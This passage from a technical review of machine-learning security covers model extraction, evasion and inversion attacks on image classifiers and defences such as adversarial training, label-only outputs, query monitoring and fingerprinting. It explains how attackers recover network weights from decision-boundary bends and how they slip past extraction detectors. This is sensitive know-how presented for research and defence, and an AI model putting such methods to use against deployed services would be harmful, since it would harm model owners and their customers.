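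Chen, Dong and colleagues then broke this defence for very small networks with two classes. For $n$ neurons in $k$ hidden layers, the computation grows roughly as $n\,2^{n^2+n+k}$. With two hidden layers, going from four neurons to ten multiplies it by about $3\times10^{27}$. Some of their networks had 100,000 parameters, but none had more than four hidden neurons.

### Bends in the decision boundary

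Carlini and colleagues avoided both this exponential growth and the restriction to two classes by looking for kinks on the decision boundary, where an attacker can detect them using only labels.

The attacker starts with two inputs that receive different labels and repeatedly halves the line between them, each time keeping the half whose ends still have different labels. Forty queries shrink the interval by a factor of about a trillion. Lowd and Meek's spammer used the same bisection to find a filter's threshold, and hard-label evasion attacks such as HopSkipJump begin with it. Carlini and colleagues cite none of these evasion attacks, and bisection is a standard tool, so extraction and evasion researchers probably adopted it independently.

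After the bisection, an evasion attacker follows the boundary towards the original image. A label-only inversion attacker instead moves away from the boundary, into the class. An extraction attacker follows the boundary in a straight line until it bends.

Suppose the example network answers "dog" when $s$ is positive and "car" otherwise. The decision boundary is the line $x_1-3x_2+5=0$ while the neuron is off and $7x_1-7=0$ while it is on. The two lines meet at $(1,2)$, so the boundary bends there. Carlini and colleagues call this a dual point because it lies on both the decision boundary and the line where the neuron switches.

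One dual point isn't enough to determine the neuron's line. But if the same neuron also bends the boundary with a third class at $(2,0)$, the line through both points is $2x_1+x_2=4$, which gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor.

With three inputs, the points where the neuron switches on or off form a plane, and the boundary bends along a line in that plane. The attacker finds this line by measuring the boundary's slope on each side of the bend. To measure a slope, the attacker steps slightly off the boundary along one input, then bisects along another to get back to it. Two of these lines determine the neuron's plane. Lines from different neurons almost never lie in a common plane, so the attacker can also tell which bends come from the same neuron. The same method works with thousands of inputs. HopSkipJump, by contrast, needs only a rough estimate of the slope.

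Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can compute its outputs for any input and treat the second layer as the first. Deeper layers require more dual points, because when a neuron is off, the weights connecting it to the next layer have no effect and can't be recovered from that input. In Carlini and colleagues' main experiment, a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later ones could require millions.

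To find a neuron's sign, the attacker moves along the boundary in both directions from a dual point and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. A neuron passes its changes forward when it is on, so later neurons tend to switch sooner on the side where it is on. The attacker repeats this at many dual points and takes a majority vote. If each comparison is right 55% of the time, about 1,000 comparisons give 99% confidence.

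### A network with 832 hidden neurons

Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 935,370 parameters and a total of 832 neurons in four hidden layers. It had no convolutional layers and was only 52% accurate. Recovering the weights up to sign took about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with a graphics processor. Recovering the signs took another 8.5 hours, and all of them were correct.

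However, they tested the steps separately and with help an outsider wouldn't have. They computed the boundary's slope from the real weights and assumed they had already recovered all earlier layers perfectly. The 16 hours also exclude sorting the dual points by neuron, which they expected to take weeks.

Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, list further shortcuts in the code, such as reading the outputs of hidden neurons and the gap between the top scores. When they removed only the access to this gap, the attack found 24 of a small network's 256 weight vectors, down from 142. The original experiment is good evidence that the shape of the boundary can determine the weights of a network as large as the one it used, but it doesn't show that an outsider could extract such a network in a day.

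### Neurons that never switch

Carlini and colleagues state that the number of queries and the running time grow only polynomially with the size of the network. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, object that this assumes the attacker can find, with reasonable effort, where every neuron bends the decision boundary. A neuron that is on for almost every input rarely bends it, so those bends can be hard to find.

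In 20-layer networks trained on images of digits and clothing and tested with random inputs, the lowest chance of switching among each layer's neurons fell exponentially with depth. If that chance halved with every layer, for example, it would be about one in a million by the twentieth. The attack found a neuron's bends at a rate proportional to how often the neuron switched.

Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, but one that is always on affects every later layer, and an attacker who can't recover it has to treat its output as zero. When Ito and colleagues left out one such neuron in the ninth layer, the recovered weights in the tenth were slightly wrong. Collecting more dual points reduced the error at first, but then stopped helping.

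Cross-layer extraction handles neurons that are always on. Such a neuron is a linear function, so the attacker can combine its effect with the next layer's weights and recover both from bends in that layer. The copy has different weights from the target but gives the same answers as long as the neuron stays on.

Whether extraction takes polynomial time therefore depends on the goal. Recovering every weight can take exponentially many queries, and it is impossible if a neuron never switches. Matching the target on nearly all inputs may still be feasible. However, Ito and colleagues used random noise to estimate how often neurons switch, and a neuron that never switches when the input is noise might switch when the input is a photograph.

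### The first complete attacks

Two papers from 2026 made the attack much faster. Carlini and colleagues had compared pairs of dual points using a slow matrix calculation. In *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead roughly estimated the neuron's weights from each dual point and checked which estimates pointed the same way. For 2,000 dual points, this cut the sorting time from 847 hours to about a minute.

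They also estimate that the original method would have taken over 800,000 hours to sort 100,000 dual points for the first layer of the 832-neuron network, far longer than the weeks that Carlini and colleagues expected. The newer attack took 6.4 hours on that layer, although it still used the real gradients to find the dual points.

The other paper, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026), finds the signs without further queries. In the two-input example, the direction at right angles to the boundary is $(1,-3)$ while the neuron is off and $(7,0)$ while it is on. The difference, $(6,3)$, is three times the neuron's weights. Because the direction on the "on" side always contains a multiple of the weights, the angle between that direction and the weights varies more across dual points than it does on the "off" side, which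 identifies the two sides. With 50 dual points per neuron, Ito and colleagues recovered 506 of 510 signs in a digit classifier. Walking along the boundary recovered 337, even with access to the real weights.

Ito and colleagues then carried out the whole attack on trained classifiers of digits and clothing, using only labels. They recovered every neuron that was active for more than 1% of random inputs, and the copies agreed with the targets on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random inputs. Carlini and colleagues had recently added a complete attack to their own paper, but Ito and colleagues point out that its target was an artificial network whose weights make the neurons' signs unusually easy to find.

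Chen, Tang and colleagues also recovered the convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier. A convolutional layer uses the same weights across the image, so bends from different positions all help to determine those weights.

| Attack | Target | Hidden neurons | Queries | Labels only? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Dong and colleagues | Two-class networks | up to 4 | – | yes |
| Carlini and colleagues | CIFAR-10 classifier | 832 | – | no |
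| Chen, Tang and colleagues | LeNet-5, convolutional layers | – | 2.1 billion | yes |
| Ito and colleagues | Digits or clothing, four hidden layers | 64 | 5.3 billion | yes |
| Ito and colleagues | Digits or clothing, six hidden layers | 96 | 106 billion | yes |

Almost all of the queries in the last two rows went into finding dual points, at about 265,000 queries each.

### What an exact copy would give an evasion attacker

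An exact copy gives every input the same label as the target, so any adversarial example that fools the copy also fools the target. The attacker can use any white-box method on the copy without querying the target again. The attacker can't recover the scale of the target's scores from labels, because doubling all the scores changes no label. The copy's confidences may therefore be wrong, but an evasion attack can still succeed. Chen, Dong and colleagues mention adversarial attacks as one reason to want an exact copy despite the resources it requires.

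Ito and colleagues used 5.3 billion queries to copy a network with 64 hidden neurons, far more than evasion alone would need. The direct label-only attack on the Azure digit classifier used 671 queries per image, and at that rate 5.3 billion queries would be enough to alter almost eight million images. This fits the earlier theoretical result that evading a classifier can take far fewer queries than copying it.

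A partly recovered network may not make a good surrogate either. Biswas and colleagues recovered some of the weights of two CIFAR-10 classifiers and used the targets' labels to train the rest. Even with the shortcuts in the code, the copies agreed with their targets on only 56% and 58% of inputs, though they did better than copies made by ordinary distillation.

The label-only attacks also assume that the attacker knows the network's architecture. Shen and colleagues removed this assumption in practice, but only for attackers who see raw scores. Most of the work applies only to fully connected ReLU networks, but image classifiers usually have convolutional layers or other structures.

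Finally, the attacker must be able to submit inputs with very precise values. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which may be too coarse to measure a slight bend in the boundary. Hard-label evasion is less affected by this limit because it only needs an image on the wrong side of the boundary.

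## 2022 to 2026: defences against one attack that change exposure to another

Returning only labels, the defence that the cryptographers set out to break, hinders evasion, extraction and inversion alike. Most other defences are aimed at one of the three, and because the attacks share techniques, such a defence can also change how well the others work. Adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion, is an example. The owner attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it the right labels for the resulting adversarial examples. In the form that Mądry and colleagues used, the owner looks for weights $w$ that solve

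$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(f_w(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

### Copying a robust model

Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022), in *Careful What You Wish For*, tested whether this makes a model easier to extract. They trained classifiers for digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, first normally and then with adversarial examples added to the training set. They queried the house-number and CIFAR-10 classifiers with up to 50,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, and the digit classifier with pictures of clothing. They then used the returned confidences to train copies with a different architecture. The table shows how accurate the house-number copies were, where "one step" means the fast gradient sign method and "many steps" means projected gradient descent.

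| Target's training | 15,000 queries | 25,000 queries | 50,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.2% | 71.7% | 84.3% |
| Adversarial, one step, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 62.9% | 78.1% | 86.4% |
| Adversarial, many steps, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | 63.1% | 75.2% | 86.8% |
| Adversarial, many steps, $\varepsilon=0.10$ | 65.4% | 76.3% | 85.7% |

Fidelity was less than a point higher in each case. Across the three tasks, the copies of robust models had up to 1.2 times the accuracy and fidelity of the others. The gap narrows with more queries. Khaled and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the two-point gap that remains at 50,000 queries may be due to chance.

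Their robust targets were also unusual in being slightly more accurate than the ordinary model (96.3% to 96.5%, against 96.1%), since adversarial training normally reduces accuracy. Khaled and colleagues made their adversarial examples in advance instead of throughout training, which usually gives a weaker defence, so their result may not hold for more robust models.

Copies of the robust models withstood adversarial examples about as well as the originals did, and better than copies of ordinary models. However, Khaled and colleagues explain that the examples were made to fool the original models, so they fooled the copies less. An attacker who made examples to fool a copy directly might do better.

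Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, ran that harder test. Their attacker sees only labels and has no real images. A generator makes images with the attacker's own copy as a guide, so the attack needs no gradient estimation. The attacker then alters each image to make the copy $g$ less certain, by raising the entropy of its confidences:

$$H(g(x))=-\sum_k g_k(x)\log g_k(x)$$

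With two classes, confidences of (0.9, 0.1) have an entropy of 0.33, and confidences of (0.5, 0.5) have the maximum entropy of 0.69. Images for which the copy's confidences have high entropy lie near its decision boundary, and the target's labels for them show where that boundary is wrong.

The target, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, was 82.6% accurate on ordinary images and 47.9% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. The copy reached 77.9% and 39.5% after 38.4 million queries. Another copy, trained adversarially on the target's labels for generated images, reached only 36.2% and 11.4%.

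Yuan and colleagues credit part of their success to maximising the entropy of the copy's confidences. An earlier method instead minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between those confidences and equal values for all $K$ classes. As written, the two goals are identical, because the divergence equals $\log K-H(g(x))$. The earlier method also limited how far an image could move. In a smaller experiment with real images, removing this limit raised the copy's robust accuracy from 14.9% to 18.3%, while switching to entropy added less than a percentage point.

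A robust copy is a much better surrogate for attacking a robust target. The next table gives the share of all test images that the target classified correctly before the attacker altered them and incorrectly afterwards. The attacker could change each value in an image by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels.

| Where the attacker made the examples | Queries to train the surrogate | Success |
|---|---|---|
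| On the target itself (white-box) | – | 31.3% |
| On a robust model trained on the target's data | none | 24.3% |
| On Yuan and colleagues' copy | 38.4 million | 24.6% |
| On a copy made with MAZE | 30 million | 10.1% |
| On a copy made with Truong and colleagues' method | 20 million | 9.1% |

Extraction therefore helped evasion here, and it helped more than twice as much when the copy reproduced the target's robustness. But the copy did no better than a robust model trained on the target's data without any queries, so the queries only made up for the data the attacker lacked.

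### Inverting a robust model

Adversarial training could make inversion easier because it removes many of the meaningless images that an inversion attack can get stuck on. Mejia, Gamble and colleagues (2019), in *Robust or Private?*, found signs of this on CIFAR-10, using white-box access. They started from a plain grey image and followed the gradient towards a class such as "bird". An ordinary network classified the image as a bird within three steps, but its finished images were full of repeated patterns. An adversarially trained network of the same design took 1,136 steps, but its images were clearer and showed a single animal.

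The robust network's images were also closer to the nearest training image, at an average distance of 82, compared with 97 for the other network. This is weak evidence about privacy, because a picture of a typical bird doesn't reveal anyone's identity and the nearest training image was selected using the network under attack.

Face recognition is a better test, but the results depend on how the reconstructed faces are judged. Torp and colleagues found in 2026 that, for three defences against inversion, a formula based on a network's accuracy on ordinary and adversarial images closely predicted how many reconstructed faces an evaluation model would recognise (the fit was 0.952, where 1 is perfect). More robust networks leaked more. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) applied the same formula to other defences and training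 methods, and the fit fell to 0.317. Adversarially trained networks, in particular, seemed to leak far less than predicted.

Smith and colleagues doubted the measurements. They changed the attack's loss function, made its steps ten times larger, and scored the reconstructions with a second, adversarially trained evaluation model. Of the reconstructions from one adversarially trained network, the ordinary evaluator recognised 43.0% and the adversarially trained one recognised 90.1%. With the stronger attacks and the new evaluator, the fit rose to 0.740.

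I would not read the 90.1% as proof that robust networks leak more than ordinary ones.

Undefended networks of the same architecture leaked more than 43% as measured by the ordinary evaluator. The robust evaluator may favour reconstructions from robust networks because it relies on features similar to theirs. Smith and colleagues treat neither evaluator as ground truth, and Ho and colleagues had already shown that evaluation models can accept faces of the wrong person.

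If the relationship does hold, a defence that reduces inversion also makes a model easier to fool. Some recent defences had seemed to avoid this trade-off. One of them, NegLS, suppresses the gradients that the standard attack follows. The ordinary evaluator recognised only 10.5% of reconstructions from a network defended this way, but 69.2% under the adapted attacks. All these attackers had white-box access, so the results don't show how much a model's robustness would help an attacker who can only send queries.

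### Returning only labels

Hiding a model's confidence scores slows attackers but doesn't stop them. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times as many queries to extract models that returned only labels. Later attacks also succeeded with only labels. RayS evaded CIFAR-10 classifiers, BREP-MI and LOKT inverted face recognisers, and Ito and colleagues recovered almost all the active neurons of small networks.

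How much the defence slows an attacker depends on the task. In the tests of DaST, the defence halved the transfer rate on CIFAR-10 but made no difference to attacks on the Azure digit classifier. In every case, it withholds the confidence of each prediction from customers who need it.

### What explanations give away

Hiding confidence scores achieves little if the service also explains its predictions. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. A common explanation of an image classifier's prediction is the input gradient, shown as a map of the pixels that matter most. Black-box attackers would otherwise use most of their queries to estimate this gradient.

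For a linear score $w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$, so a single gradient query reveals every weight. For a network with $d$ inputs and one hidden layer of $h$ ReLU neurons, the review cites a proof by Milli and colleagues that roughly $h\log h$ gradient queries are enough under certain conditions, whereas at least on the order of $dh$ label queries are needed. With 784 pixels and 100 neurons, that is about 460 gradient queries against 78,400 label queries, ignoring constant factors. In an experiment on handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries or 1,000 label queries. However, each gradient contains at least 784 numbers, so the attacker needed fewer queries but not less information.

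Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara (2021), in *MEGEX*, used returned gradients in data-free extraction. They took the method of Truong and colleagues and replaced its estimated gradients with the exact ones. This removes one query in seven, but the better gradients matter more:

| Queries (CIFAR-10) | Copy's accuracy, estimated gradients | Copy's accuracy, returned gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33.6% | 72.1% |
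| 10 million | 74.5% | 90.4% |
| 20 million | 80.6% | 92.3% |

Truong and colleagues had themselves reported 88.1% after 20 million queries, so the final gap may be closer to four points than twelve. On house numbers, an easier task, both versions reached 92.5%. Using exact gradients did not stop the slope of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from vanishing.

An evasion attacker gains more directly, because the gradient in every answer lets them run a white-box attack at one query per step without a copy of the model.

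Counterfactual explanations, which Otto and colleagues used to recover linear models, instead reveal points near the decision boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, trained copies on the original queries and the counterfactuals. The target models predicted income, reoffending and credit default. With 250 queries drawn from the right population, the copies reached a fidelity of about 90% or more on all three tasks.

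They compared this with ordinary extraction, which reached only 81.3% on the income data despite using 8,059 queries. But the ordinary copy was 76.06% accurate, almost exactly the share of people in the data who earn $50,000 or less, so it had probably learned to give that answer for nearly everyone. That makes it a poor baseline. A weaker version of the attack, in which the attacker knew nothing about the population and sent random inputs, got about 85% fidelity from 1,000 queries, only a few points better than a constant answer.

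Explanations can also expose the customer's own data, which is a different kind of inversion from reconstructing the training set. Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the input features. In a linear model with independent features, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where $\bar x_i$ is its average. If the weight is 2, the average age is 30 and age receives a value of 10, the customer is 35. Anyone who knows the model and sees the report can work this out, even if the customer was never in the training data. Luo and colleagues, whose work the review covers, showed that approximate versions of this attack work on commercial services.

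Adding noise to explanations does not reliably prevent extraction. Oksuz and colleagues cite one test in which altering explanation maps changed the accuracy of stolen copies by at most 0.65 percentage points. Generating counterfactuals with differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness, did reduce extraction to near the level seen when no counterfactuals were given. However, this noise can also make the counterfactuals less useful to customers.

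### Watching the queries

Growing a training set from a few images, as Papernot and colleagues did, produces many queries at similar distances from one another. Gradient estimation does the same on a smaller scale. PRADA, a detector from 2018, measures how far each new query lies from the client's earlier ones and raises an alarm when the distances stop following the bell curve typical of ordinary use.

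*AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) tested PRADA on surrogate training against a digit classifier, but not on gradient estimation.

| Source of the extraction queries | Extraction queries flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One client | 46.2% | 100% |
| Several clients, each judged separately | 0% | – |
| Several clients, judged together | 83.1% | 100% |
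| Several clients, judged together, amid mostly ordinary traffic | 99.3% | 1% |

A detector that flagged everything would have matched the apparently near-perfect detection in the last row, because ordinary queries made up about 99% of the traffic. Monitoring therefore worked in this test only when extraction queries made up most of those the detector examined together.

Once an attacker has copied a model, they can make adversarial examples on the copy offline and send the target one query per image, which leaves no cluster of similar queries to detect. The owner therefore has to detect the extraction before the copy is finished. Explanations make that harder, because a few hundred queries for counterfactuals can look like normal use.

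*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for generative models that is meant to make extra accounts less useful instead of detecting them. Generative models use random numbers to choose among possible answers. Under the defence, accounts that send similar requests receive answers based on the same random numbers, while the answers within any one account stay independent and keep their usual quality. A small language model trained on a larger model's ordinary answers improved from 43.6% to 73.4% on school mathematics problems, but only to 62.7% when the larger model used the defence. A classifier normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, so it has no randomness to share across accounts.

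### Adversarial examples as fingerprints

Transfer can also serve the defender. If a copy inherits weaknesses that independently trained models lack, the owner can use them to recognise it. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, searched for adversarial examples that transfer to copies and to nothing else. They scored an example $x$ with intended wrong label $t$ by

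$$\text{score}(x,t)=p_S\,(1-p_R)$$

where $p_S$ is the share of copies that give it the label $t$ and $p_R$ is the share of independent models that do.

The owner trains 18 copies and 18 independent models, searches for small changes to inputs that raise the score, and keeps the examples that score at least 0.95. One failure among the copies or one success among the independent models lowers the score to 0.944, so the owner keeps only examples that separate the two groups perfectly. The owner then sends these examples to a suspect model and counts how often it gives the intended labels. If the count exceeds a set threshold, the owner concludes that the model is a copy.

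Copies and independent models were less clearly separated when the test used CIFAR-10 models not used in the search. With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, copies gave the intended label 85% of the time and independent models 42%, and the threshold was 63%. With changes of up to 0.15, the figures were 98% and 75%, with a threshold of 87%. Independent models often gave the intended label too because they had learned from the same data and confused the same similar classes, such as cats and dogs.

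Lukas and colleagues report an area under the ROC curve of 1.0, meaning that every copy scored higher than every independent model. An earlier fingerprint, IPGuard, reached 0.63, where guessing gives 0.5. The test used only ten unseen copies and independent models. Even if that means ten of each, a method that wrongly flagged a quarter of independent models as copies would still have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes on ten.

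The comparison with IPGuard also bears on how much extraction helps evasion. IPGuard uses adversarial examples close to the target's boundary without selecting them for transfer to copies. These examples fooled copies 17.6% of the time and independent models trained on the same task 16.3% of the time, so on them a copy resembled the target hardly more than an independent model did. Lukas and colleagues had to search for the weaknesses that only copies share with the target.

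The fingerprint survived fine-tuning, the removal of many weights and several kinds of extraction. Adversarial training, the standard defence against evasion, erased this evidence of theft when applied to the copy. The copy then gave only 15% of the intended labels, below the 75% threshold.

Ownership tests can also lead to false accusations. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (2026) requires that independently trained models be unlikely to give any fingerprint its intended label. Many of Lukas and colleagues' examples would individually fail this standard. *Holmes* (2025) reports that dataset inference, another ownership test, wrongly identified separately trained models as stolen from one another when their training data was similar.

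## 2023 to 2026: proposals to combine the attacks and what tests have shown

In their survey of evasion attacks, Suya and colleagues described five ways an evasion attacker could use extraction and inversion, but tested none. They expected extraction to supply better surrogates and inversion to supply better data. An attacker could identify the target's type of architecture and choose matching surrogates, or copy only what makes the target vulnerable. The attacker could also train a query generator on other models before using it on the target, or use inversion to obtain images that resemble the training data. Finally, the attacker could alternate between extraction and inversion so that each improves the other.

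Later studies tested parts of the first two ideas. Much of the evidence on the others comes from experiments with different aims.

### Matching surrogates to the target

Identifying a model's architecture should take far less information than copying the model, since picking one of eight families takes three bits and a copy may have millions of weights. Suya and colleagues cite work by Oh, Schiele and Fritz on reverse-engineering black-box networks, and suggest that an attacker who knows the target's family could search the large literature on transfer for what transfers well to it. They expect this to help most when the attacker's data closely resemble the target's training data.

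In the tests of DaST, switching to a surrogate closely related to the target greatly raised the transfer rate, though not for every attack. The researchers already knew the target's architecture, so the experiment does not show whether an outsider could find such a surrogate.

How the target was trained can matter much more than its architecture. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, attacked two ResNet-50 ImageNet classifiers, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. The attacks could change each pixel value by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. All the surrogates had ordinary training. The table shows how often three of the strongest attacks changed the target's prediction.

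| Attack | Use of surrogates | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LGV | transfers examples from variants of one surrogate | 90.1% | 2.9% |
| TREMBA | trains a generator on four surrogates, then searches its inputs with queries to the target | 89.6% | 3.6% |
| BASES | adjusts the weight of each of ten surrogates to the target's answers | 81.1% | 2.8% |

LGV's surrogate was a wider version of the same network, so the architectures matched closely in both columns. The Square attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded 16% of the time on the adversarially trained target and beat all three, so an attacker can do worse with a badly chosen surrogate than with none.

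Djilani and colleagues then ran the attacks with adversarially trained surrogates. One of the new targets was Swin-L, a large transformer that was the most robust single model in their study.

| Target | Attack | Ordinary surrogates | Robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | GHOST | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | BASES | 81.1% | 17.9% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | TREMBA | 89.6% | 67.5% |
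| Robust Swin-L | GHOST | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Robust Swin-L | BASES | 1.3% | 12.6% |

Across all the attacks, robust surrogates lowered success against the ordinary target by 35 percentage points and raised it against robust targets by about six, a large gain where the starting rate is often close to 1%. Even AutoAttack, with white-box access, fooled Swin-L only 26% of the time. Square, a direct attack, succeeded 8.7% of the time, and switching to robust surrogates moved BASES from far below that rate to somewhat above it.

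GHOST's robust surrogate was a convolutional network, unlike Swin-L, so a match in robustness can help even when the architectures differ. Djilani and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the models' input gradients on 1,000 images. The gradients of robust targets aligned more closely with those of robust surrogates than with those of ordinary ones, across very different architectures, as expected from the linear estimate of Demontis and colleagues. The BASES result is harder to interpret because its robust surrogates included Swin-B, a smaller network with the same architecture and defence as the target, so it benefited from both kinds of match.

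One defended model in the study averages a robust network with an ordinary one. It ranked second among the models against AutoAttack, yet several black-box attacks fooled it more often than they fooled much simpler adversarially trained networks. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this is because ordinary surrogates resemble the model's ordinary half.

The surrogates and targets were all public models trained on ImageNet, and the tests involved no extraction. An attacker would still have to find out whether the target is robust, which might take only a few trial examples from each kind of surrogate. At GHOST's success rates, 20 examples from each against the ordinary ResNet-50 would give about ten successes with the ordinary surrogate and four with the robust one. Against the robust Swin-L, the ordinary surrogate would give about none and the robust one about two. Even if all 40 examples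 failed, that would suggest a robust target. If this works, the most useful thing to extract from a target may be whether it was trained to be robust.

### Copying the boundary

Suya and colleagues also propose copying only the target's weak spots, which they expect to be easier than copying all its behaviour. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, came close to testing this. Their attack concentrates its queries where the target is least certain, and they measured how well adversarial examples transferred from the resulting copies.

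The attacker starts with 20,000 images of random noise and queries the target with all of them. The score of an image $x$ is

$$-\max_k f_k(x)$$

so the best images are those for which the target's highest confidence is lowest. The attacker keeps the 6,000 best, adds fresh noise to them to make 20,000 new images, and repeats. Every image and its answer go into the training set for the copy. After 40 rounds on CIFAR-10, the attacker has used 820,000 queries, counting the first batch.

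Suppose that three images get these confidences from a target with four classes:

| Image | Confidences | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | −0.90 |
| B | 0.49, 0.48, 0.02, 0.01 | −0.49 |
| C | 0.34, 0.33, 0.32, 0.01 | −0.34 |

Image B lies almost on the boundary between two classes, and C lies near a place where three classes meet. Because C has the better score, the search tends to reach a boundary and then move along it towards points where more classes meet. It covers much of the boundary without estimating gradients. The search needs only the highest confidence, so it can work with services that return top-k confidences, but not with those that return only hard labels.

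Yuan and colleagues had also looked for uncertain inputs when they copied robust models, but they used the uncertainty of their own copy, which requires no queries to the target. Biton Dor and Mirsky use the target's uncertainty instead. This avoids relying on a poor early copy, but the attacker must query the target even on images that turn out to be uninformative.

They tested the attack on pictures of clothing, CIFAR-10 and larger photographs of ten monkey species. They made adversarial examples on each copy with ten gradient steps and counted how many fooled the target. DeGAN and Black-Box Ripper are earlier extraction attacks that use image generators.

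| Extraction method | Queries (CIFAR-10) | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | 10 million | 36.0% | 35.0% | 10.7% | 27.2% |
| DeGAN | 12.2 million | 35.0% | 85.0% | 9.2% | 43.1% |
| Black-Box Ripper | 604 million | 44.0% | 86.6% | 49.7% | 60.1% |
| Boundary sampling | 0.82 million | 87.6% | 90.4% | 68.7% | 82.2% |

Average transfer rose from 60% to 82%, with less than 1/700 as many queries as Black-Box Ripper used on CIFAR-10. Most of the improvement came from the clothing and monkey images. Transfer rose by less than four percentage points on CIFAR-10, where DeGAN and Black-Box Ripper already transferred well.

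To test whether the boundary was responsible, Biton Dor and Mirsky reversed the search to find the images the target was most confident about. They also trained copies on mixtures of both kinds of image.

| Images used to train the copy | Queries | Clothing | CIFAR-10 | Monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain only | normal | 87.6% | 90.4% | 68.7% |
| Confident only | normal | 74.6% | 88.9% | 48.2% |
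| Half of each | about normal | 90.7% | 88.1% | 43.6% |
| All of both | double | 91.5% | 92.2% | 58.4% |

Confident images alone gave an average transfer rate of 70.6%, ten points higher than Black-Box Ripper's. So only about half of the 22-point improvement comes from aiming at the boundary, and the rest seems to come from other parts of the method.

On clothing, the copy trained on an equal mix of the two kinds of image was less accurate than the one trained on uncertain images alone (83.2% against 86.3%), yet its adversarial examples transferred slightly more often. Biton Dor and Mirsky explain this by the way white-box attacks work. Such an attack starts from an ordinary photograph, usually well inside its class, and follows the copy's gradient to the boundary. A copy can have the boundary in the right place and still have a gradient that points in a poor direction at the start. On the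 monkeys, however, the mixtures did worse than uncertain images alone in both accuracy and transfer. Vulnerability evidently depends on more than the boundary, and the best set of queries differs from task to task.

The 82% is also partly due to an easy test. None of the targets had a defence, and each pixel value could change by 30 of 255 brightness levels, nearly four times the limit that Yuan and colleagues used and more than seven times the one in *RobustBlack*. The earlier methods may also have underperformed. Copies made with Truong and colleagues' method reached only 58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in this test, while Miura and colleagues got 74.5% from it with the same number of queries, on a different target. The test also didn't include an ordinary network trained on real images without queries, which did as well as a stolen copy in Yuan and colleagues' tests.

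Architecture may also matter here. The monkey copies had the same architecture as their target. When Biton Dor and Mirsky attacked three other targets using the same type of copy each time, the copies were 16 to 26 points less accurate than the targets, compared with 8 points in the main CIFAR-10 test. They do not report transfer rates for these copies.

The rates may also include images that the target would have misclassified anyway. The CIFAR-10 target got 17.5% of unaltered test images wrong, and the description of the test does not say that these were left out. Even a few such inputs can distort a result. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated a study of attacks on automatic hate-speech detectors, some made directly on the detectors and some on surrogates trained to imitate them. They confirmed the study's overall findings but thought that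 it had slightly overestimated how well the attacks worked. The original researchers had used a lower threshold to select texts for one detector than to judge the attacks on it, so 6 of the 120 texts counted as successes before anyone changed them. On a fresh sample, the direct attacks succeeded about six percentage points less often on average. The same mistake would inflate the measured rate of transfer from a surrogate, because texts that already evaded the detector would count as successful transfers.

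### A head start for the query generator

Data-free extraction usually begins with a generator whose weights are random, so the first queries are close to noise. Suya and colleagues propose training the generator on other models first. The attacker owns these models, so it can compute their gradients exactly without querying the target. Training then continues on the target with estimated gradients.

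How much reusing a generator could help depends on how much of what it learns is specific to one target. Its ability to produce varied, structured images should carry over to attacks on another model trained on similar data. But MAZE and the attack by Truong and colleagues also train the generator to find images on which the target and the copy disagree, and those images change with every update to the copy. A generator that is good at finding disagreements between one target and its copy has no obvious advantage with a different target and copy.

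Earlier results suggest that better gradients help most early in extraction. In Miura and colleagues' tests, exact gradients from the target improved the copy far more after one million queries than after 20 million. Pretraining also supplies exact gradients, but from a model other than the target, so it would probably help less.

Suya and colleagues point out that researchers had already pretrained generators on surrogates to produce adversarial examples directly, then adjusted them with queries. TREMBA, which was included in the *RobustBlack* tests, is similar but searches over the generator's inputs instead of retraining the generator. Its fall from 89.6% to 3.6% shows that the queries to the target couldn't make up for a generator trained on the wrong kind of surrogate, even though both targets had learned the same task.

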